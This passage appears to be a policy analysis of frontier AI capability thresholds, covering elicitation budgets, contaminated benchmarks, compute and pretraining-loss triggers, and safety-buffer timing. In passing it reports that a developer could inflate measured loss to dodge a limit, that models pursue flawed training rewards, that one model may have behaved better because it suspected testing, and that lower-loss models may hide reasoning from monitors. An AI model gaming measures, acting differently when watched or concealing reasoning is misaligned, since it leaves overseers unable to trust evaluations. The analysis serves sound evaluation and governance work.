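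This model was already above the threshold when it was released, but the developer's testing budget was too small to show it. A model can also cross the threshold after release, as methods that were too expensive or didn't exist become common. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier and did about equally well on AISI's shorter tasks. Better models can also improve the performance of weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote agent software that improved the performance of GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model already on the market, without retraining it. The software got better as Opus spent more effort on reasoning. Releasing a new model could therefore make an older one more dangerous.

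### Scores that are too high

Leaked test questions can instead make a test overstate what a model can do. If the model saw the answers in training, its score partly measures memory. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions have leaked, and the model gets all of them right, along with 40 percent of the other 70. It scores 58 percent, although it can solve only about 40 percent of such problems when it hasn't seen the answers. If safeguards are required at 50 percent, the developer will add safeguards that the model may not need.

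Developers don't need the exact questions to produce this error. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that the tasks in METR's suite have public descriptions, so a developer could buy or generate training examples that closely resemble them. The post doesn't prove that anyone has done this. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats leaks as a problem for any fixed bank of questions and calls for testers to report where their questions came from.

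The obvious way to keep a test clean is to use new questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's replacement benchmark for Astra used recent vulnerabilities, and that the model scored 39 percent on it after scoring 100 percent on the original. Even a clean test can overstate a model's ability if it checks the wrong thing. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written solutions that had passed a popular coding test.

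Leaked test answers do little to weaken the case that a failing model lacks a capability, because seeing some of the answers should have made the test easier. Leaks matter more once models start to pass. A developer that wants to release a model can then dismiss a high score as contamination, and outsiders can't check that claim without access to the training data.

### What the remedies cost

Companies could agree on a standard elicitation effort, with minimum budgets, tools and fine-tuning for each kind of test. METR finds that only seven of twelve company policies commit to full elicitation. One of the better frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated ties elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but doesn't specify those resources.

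Cost is a modest obstacle for today's tests. AISI's attempts, capped at 50 million tokens, averaged about $10 each, so five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost around $3,600 per model. But AISI expects tasks that take a person a week to need billions of tokens. At $85 per 100 million tokens, an attempt using one billion would cost $850, and five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost about $300,000. AISI has published a tool that reduces the cost somewhat by stopping a test once its estimates are precise enough.

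A standard also has to stay fixed if people are to compare models over time, but a fixed standard becomes outdated as models improve. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it deliberately keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress. Without the cap, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of token budgets instead of at one. This allows fair comparisons and shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If the score had levelled off, that is decent evidence that more computing won't help with that set-up, though different software might.

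*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. A detailed public standard for these techniques would help attackers as well as testers.

Adding a margin to the score is cheaper, and it is one way to build the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended. In the hacking example, a tenfold increase in budget raises the score by 18 points, so a developer that tests only with 2 million tokens would have to act at 2 percent instead of 20. Solving one task in fifty would then set off the trigger, and many of the alarms would be false. The right margin also differs between subjects, and 18 points would be far too much for a test that behaves like HealthBench. The developer therefore still has to run some expensive tests to learn how large the margin should be.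 The margin also needs a limit, because without one no model could pass. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

Retesting after release can account for methods that nobody knew about during the first test. OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the timing to the company. A firmer rule would require a retest when prices fall by some factor or when new agent software clearly improves a similar model. The developer would have to retest every model still in use, including updated versions. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, which no model had done before.

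A retest is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can't do any of this to their copies. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to do the expensive elicitation before release and leave a larger margin for what it can't foresee.

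## Training compute and prediction loss as substitute triggers

Drawing out a model's full ability takes time and money, and it can't begin until the model exists. A company or regulator can avoid much of this expense and delay by using a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the dangerous ability. Several laws already use training compute this way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training.

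A developer can measure training compute and prediction loss far more precisely than a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. But someone still has to judge how much danger a given amount of compute or loss implies, and the answer changes as companies find new ways to improve their models.

| Measure | When the developer can know it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better algorithms and data; computing time in use |
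| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured during it | Reinforcement learning; tools; computing time in use |
| Index of many benchmarks | After post-training | Abilities that the benchmarks don't cover |
| Test of a dangerous ability | After post-training and elicitation | Abilities that nobody listed |

### How the laws count compute

Engineers usually estimate the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining as

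*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A model that uses 200 billion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows the approximate total before it starts. Outsiders can make a rough check from the number of chips and how long they ran.

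Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and is therefore classified as having systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under the Act's recitals, this total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

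California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a safety framework for its models above the threshold. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

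The model in the example would be well over the European compute threshold and at about a quarter of the Californian one. Developers whose models cross these thresholds have to test and report, but neither law bans the models for crossing them. The developer's capability thresholds are supposed to determine any further measures.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

This arrangement depends on the most capable models exceeding the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures.

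The law may still cover these models, depending on whether Anthropic's totals include everything that counts, such as reinforcement learning under California's law and synthetic data under Europe's. A model could be below 10²⁶ by one count and above it by another. Models that used only slightly less than 10²⁶ are still far above the European threshold, but those that used "far less" could be near or below it.

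California's law also distinguishes between the developer and the model. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its 2026 releases. So Anthropic may well have duties under the law even if many of its models don't count as frontier models. But the transparency reports and the framework apply to frontier models. If the disclosed totals match the legal count, Anthropic could release an industry-leading model without the law requiring a transparency report or a framework for it.

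According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in models' abilities. A company that did so would never meet California's definition of a frontier developer.

Better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed threshold would miss a model that it would once have caught. This is why Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted an expert panel to keep lowering the threshold.

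In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would make models more capable, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also cited growing evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that it wasn't, but progress in pretraining can also weaken a compute threshold if developers get better results from the same number of operations.

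Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. That would cover more of today's frontier models, but also some weaker ones, and it would go out of date in the same way. A law could instead impose duties on any developer that spends heavily on AI research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for that research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company's total compute may therefore remain informative after the size of its largest training run no longer is.

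### What pretraining loss measures

A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. To measure its loss, testers take a text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 50 percent, its loss is about 0.69, and at 37 percent it is about 0.99. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss *L*, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

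If a company finds a better algorithm and uses it to train a stronger model with the same number of operations, the loss falls but the compute count doesn't change. An employee of METR, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better direction than compute alone because a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Pachocki's proposal

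Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The essay included loss figures that companies usually keep secret, such as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. An unreleased model from November 2026 had reached 0.732.

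Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and the main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

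Pachocki's proposal isn't yet a trigger because, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, it doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. The question is becoming urgent because loss appears to be falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the older pace and two and a half months at the newer one.

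Someone who knows when a model will reach a loss of 0.70 still can't tell what it will be able to do at that point, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose a new model's loss is lower by 0.01. It might predict all tokens slightly better, or it might predict 99 percent of them as before and give the right answer 2.7 times the probability on the remaining 1 percent. In the second case, if that 1 percent consists of the hard steps in proofs or exploits, the model's abilities have improved much more than the change in average loss suggests. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

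*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: comparing companies, the gap between loss and evaluations that anyone can act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor on loss. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. A fall from 0.73 to 0.70 removes almost a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 7 percent if it is 0.30.

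### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. The table compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

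| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four rows are OpenAI models. Among them, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan works for a competitor and the capability scores are Anthropic's, but the losses in these four rows come from OpenAI.

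*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. A low loss is a reason to expect a capable model, but a high loss can't rule out a dangerous ability, because later training may have added it.

Other evidence supports the objection. Mowshowitz observes that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster when developers scaled up reinforcement learning and the computing time models use when they run.

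In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but Epoch AI's and METR's indices of ability didn't speed up to match, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Whatever the explanation, nobody has a stable rate for converting loss into ability.

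### How much progress a limit would leave

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a straight-line formula,

score = *a* + *bL* + *ct*,

where *L* is the loss of the underlying pretrained model, *t* is the release date, and the score is on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient *c* then gives the yearly improvement at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 points, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 52 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

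If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Ivanov considers this far from certain. Companies would probably respond to a limit by putting more money and talent into post-training, which would speed up progress at a fixed loss. On the other hand, developers of open models can improve them by training on the output of stronger closed ones, and they would gain less from this if a limit slowed the closed models. The study can't separate these effects, because no limit existed in the period it covers.

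The result is more reliable on the narrower question of whether the type of text used to measure loss matters. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, and critics suspected that the recent drop partly reflected heavier training on code. In Ivanov's data, loss on code, web text and miscellaneous material gave similar results. OpenAI's sharp drop could still have other causes, since the company concedes its test set is small.

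### Why two companies' losses can't be compared directly

The published losses of Claude 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra can't be compared directly, because the companies measured loss on different texts and in different units. Claude 1 (March 2023) had a published loss of 0.313, less than half the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), although Claude 1 was a much weaker model.

Much of the problem with units comes from the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage of 1,000 characters. Company A's tokeniser cuts it into 200 tokens and company B's into 300. The two models are equally good and give the whole passage the same probability, so the logarithms in the loss formula add up to −180 for both.

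| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 200 | 300 |
| Total loss on the passage | 180 | 180 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Loss per character | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A common limit of 0.70 per token would stop company B but not company A, even though their models predict the text equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that doesn't adjust for this would favour OpenAI. The same problem can affect one company's figures over time. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published graph may not correct for this.

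The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, as in the last row. Several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment wouldn't be hard, and Ivanov used a measure of this kind. Agreeing on a text is harder. Every company's models would have to be tested on the same text, and no company could train on it beforehand. Other companies can't train on OpenAI's private code, but only as long as OpenAI doesn't show it to them. An outside body would probably have to keep a secret collection of new text, replace it regularly and run the tests itself.

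### Gaming the measure

Even if all developers measured loss on the same text and in the same units, a developer could raise its model's measured loss without making the finished model any weaker. It could do this by changing how it ends pretraining, training partly towards a different objective, or leaving the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. This is Kaplan's second objection, and an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

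Even a crude manipulation can change the formula's result substantially. Suppose a developer makes its model always assign 10 percent of its probability to a meaningless token, then ignores that token when anyone uses the model. The probability of every correct token falls by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's, with no effect on what it could do for a customer. An auditor with access to the model would notice this trick, but the methods Kaplan describes look like ordinary engineering choices.

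Kaplan's argument is mainly about incentives. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could raise it with almost no harm to its business. But to lower its score on an index of useful abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results.

Davidmanheim partly disagrees and thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless the developer deliberately sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues accept that developers can game a loss limit, but consider it harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

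Compute counts also have loopholes. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer might lower its count by using a large model to generate excellent training data and then training a smaller model on it. The European count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the developer has to track work spread across many projects. Still, large amounts of compute are hard to hide because someone has to pay for the chips and electricity.

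### Whether a limit would make training riskier

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder with rewards, or even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one is flawed, heavy training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan connects some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also reports an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest model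 to the largest.

The audit covered only four models, and the largest, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The audit also compared models of different sizes, whereas the question is how heavier reinforcement learning affects a model of fixed size.

OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a model with a lower pretraining loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this pattern, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. He answers that the models used as monitors will also improve. They therefore disagree about whether flawed rewards or hidden reasoning is the greater danger, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

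This objection and the one about missing reinforcement learning apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A limit that also covered post-training would remove much of the incentive to shift work there.

### What the proxies are good for

Training compute works best as a filter for selecting which models need further testing. Regulators can apply it without access to the model, developers can plan for it, and it spares thousands of small companies from rules meant for a few large ones. Missing a dangerous model can do much more harm than the unnecessary testing and paperwork that come from including a harmless one, because the law may then require no further test that would catch the dangerous model. This is a reason to set the threshold low and to let regulators add models below it, as the European Commission can.

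Loss works best as an early warning. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't reach a ceiling the way a benchmark does when models solve every question. An unusually large drop would give the developer a reason to tighten monitoring and spend more on elicitation, even if it didn't know which abilities to expect. Most of the problems with comparing losses disappear when a single company measures its models on the same text with the same tokeniser.

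Someone who thinks all frontier progress is now too fast can support a hard limit on loss to gain time, even if the limit tracks particular dangers poorly. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version, in which developers train no model with a loss below the limit for at least the next few months. They judge that it would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI development. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that research on algorithms would continue under the limit, so AI capabilities could jump when the limit ended or when a competitor stole the research.

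Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: an index of ability after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. How these measures are combined matters as much as which ones are included. Suppose a policy uses two conditions, a loss below 0.89 and a capability score above 140. Of the four OpenAI models in the table, GPT-4.5 meets only the loss condition, o1 and o3 meet only the capability condition, and GPT-4o meets neither. None of them would set off a trigger that requires both conditions, but all except GPT-4o would set off one that requires either. Under the either-condition rule, a developer would also have to manipulate both measures to avoid the trigger. That rule produces more false alarms, which matters less if an alarm leads only to further testing.

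## Getting warning before the line is crossed

A warning from prediction loss or from a direct test of a dangerous ability is useful only if it leaves time to act. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) lists a lack of adequate warning signs among the features that make a danger suitable for these policies. Developers therefore have to create the warning themselves by setting the alarm at a level of ability below the dangerous one. How far below depends on how fast models improve and how slowly the company reacts.

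### How early the alarm must sound

Suppose testers can measure an ability on a scale where it makes sense to say that it has doubled, such as the length of task a model can complete. Let *r* be the rate of growth, in doublings per month. The safety buffer *b*, the gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level, is then also a number of doublings, and it must satisfy

*b* ≥ *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄) + *m*.

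Here *t*₁ is the interval between tests, *t*₂ the time to run and interpret them, *t*₃ the time to decide, *t*₄ the time to put the response in place, and *m* a margin for measurement error. The interval counts in full because a model could pass the alarm level the day after a test. The alarm level must be set at 2⁻ᵇ of the dangerous level.

Suppose ability doubles every four months. The developer tests once a month, then takes half a month to run and interpret the tests, a week to decide and six months to build the safeguards. The delays add up to 7.75 months, or 1.94 doublings. Even with perfect measurement, the developer must set the alarm at about 26 percent of the dangerous level.

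The half month is realistic for a quick test, since measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The doubling time is now slightly shorter than four months, at roughly 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That lowers the alarm level to 22 percent. The table starts from that case and changes one assumption at a time.

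| Assumption changed | Total delay | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 months | 22% |
| Ability doubles every 6.5 months | 7.75 months | 44% |
| The response takes effect at once | 1.75 months | 71% |
| Tests take six months to run and interpret | 13.25 months | 8% |
| True ability may be 2.3 times the measured one | 7.75 months | 10% |

The response takes six of the 7.75 months, so its length matters more than anything else the company controls. A company that already has its safeguards, or will stop work while it builds them, can wait until a model has about 70 percent of the dangerous ability. Otherwise, the company has to act at 22 percent, when many people will doubt that the danger is close.

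### How uncertain the measured level is

The growth rate is easier to estimate than the level a model has reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would cancel out if the developer defined the dangerous level using the same tasks, but not if the threshold describes what attackers can do in the world.

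Estimates for individual models can be much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models take about 13 months to improve from the bottom of that interval to the top. To allow for a true figure of 66 hours, a developer would have to lower the alarm from 22 percent of the dangerous level to 4 percent.

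The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, and few of them were long. As of August 2026, METR still considered readings above 16 hours unreliable. If the dangerous level were a month of human work, or about 160 hours, an alarm set at 22 percent of that level would have to go off at 35 hours, which METR couldn't measure reliably. METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new measurements in November.

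Benchmarks can also make the danger look closer than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a warning based on the benchmark could come a year and a half too early. The gap matters most for messy work such as research. It is probably smaller for hacking, where a model gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked.

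The time-horizon scale may mislead about how much warning a buffer gives. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buffer between 3 and 30 minutes would have looked generous but provided little warning. Above half an hour, the relationship is close to what the formula assumes.

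There is no comparable scale for biological weapons. Researchers can count how many novices complete a laboratory task, but they have too few results to say how fast that number grows from one model to the next. A developer therefore has to choose the buffer by judgement instead of calculating it.

### The buffers that companies have used

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied the test interval to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Anthropic was to retest a model after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set the intervals at a sixfold increase in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress.

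Testing a model each time its effective compute grows fourfold means that tests happen sooner if the company speeds up its training. With a test every six months, faster training would allow more progress between tests. But a model just below the alarm at one test could have almost four times the effective compute before the next, so the margin between the alarm and the threshold has to cover two doublings of compute for the interval alone. The rule also depends on the company's own estimate of effective compute, and later training can add large gains with little compute. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its rule to require testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also asked its staff to forecast whether test results would improve before the next round.

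Anthropic's February 2026 policy added public risk reports every three to six months. At the current doubling time, ability grows more than threefold in six months, so the reports help explain the company's reasoning but are too infrequent to warn that a threshold is about to be crossed.

Google DeepMind calls dangerous levels of capability "critical capability levels". In the 2025 versions of its framework, it runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind judged it to be below the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

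That response shortens two of the delays in the formula, but the definition of the alert threshold covers only the time until the next test. If the company tests every three months and then needs six more to build the safeguards, the threshold could meet the definition and a model could still reach the critical level six months before the safeguards are ready. The alert threshold would also have to cover response time, unless the company were willing to hold the model back.

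### Whether abilities arrive gradually

A buffer relies on models passing through the alarm level before they reach the dangerous one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) gives reasons to doubt that they will. It collects tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and argues that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

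Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the tester gives credit only if the whole answer is right. The expected score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the score goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. A tester who gave credit for each part would see steady progress. More than 92 percent of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

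Testers can see gradual progress by scoring the parts of a task separately. But an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may cause no harm, so harm can still arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill improves steadily. The right partial score is also easier to find after a jump in performance than before it, because testers have to know which steps are holding the model back.

Average performance over many tasks looks smooth even when performance on individual tasks doesn't. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If models go from always failing a dangerous task to always completing it, evaluators can't tell from a smooth trend in the average when that change will come.

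The average has risen steadily for years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that by August, progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate. Greenblatt had thought a much larger acceleration possible that year because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but several very large training runs had not produced a very large jump.

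### The UK's hardest cyber range

A result published in December 2026 looks more like a jump. AISI had built a cyber range (a simulated network for a model to attack) called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find, but this one had no deliberately planted route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), one OpenAI model failed every time and two later ones succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

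| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

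Other tests of the first two models suggest a large but more gradual improvement. On FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, Sol solved 14 percent of easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. On a set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. So Sol already had much of the skill that Zero Energy required, but the range couldn't show this because it recorded only complete break-ins.

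One of AISI's earlier ranges, a simulated attack in 32 steps, gave more warning because testers counted the steps each model completed and could see partial progress. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview 22. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

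Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole change on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 76 percent or more. If the attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and Sol's true chance of completing it was 10 percent, then Sol would fail at about 11 percent of individual steps and Astra at no more than 1.4 percent. An eightfold fall in the failure rate is a big improvement. The number of steps is invented, and real models can often recover from a failed step, but the calculation suggests that the improvement was real and that the range made it look larger than it was.

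There was also little time between the two models. OpenAI was using Sol by July 2026 and, Mathrubhumi reports, unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after delaying public access. Even a developer that had measured Sol's partial skill perfectly would have had only about two months, far less than the 7.75 months in the example. Progress reaches users in steps, one model at a time, even when it looks smooth on a chart, and a new model can skip a buffer that is smaller than the step. The buffer therefore has to be at least as large as the biggest gain the company expects from its next model.

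### How well people have forecast the gains

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be less than 40 hours. Within two months, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. By November, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough. But the increase from 24 hours to 40 is less than one doubling, or under three months of progress at the current pace. A developer that had relied on the forecast would have lost some lead time, but a moderate margin would have covered the loss.

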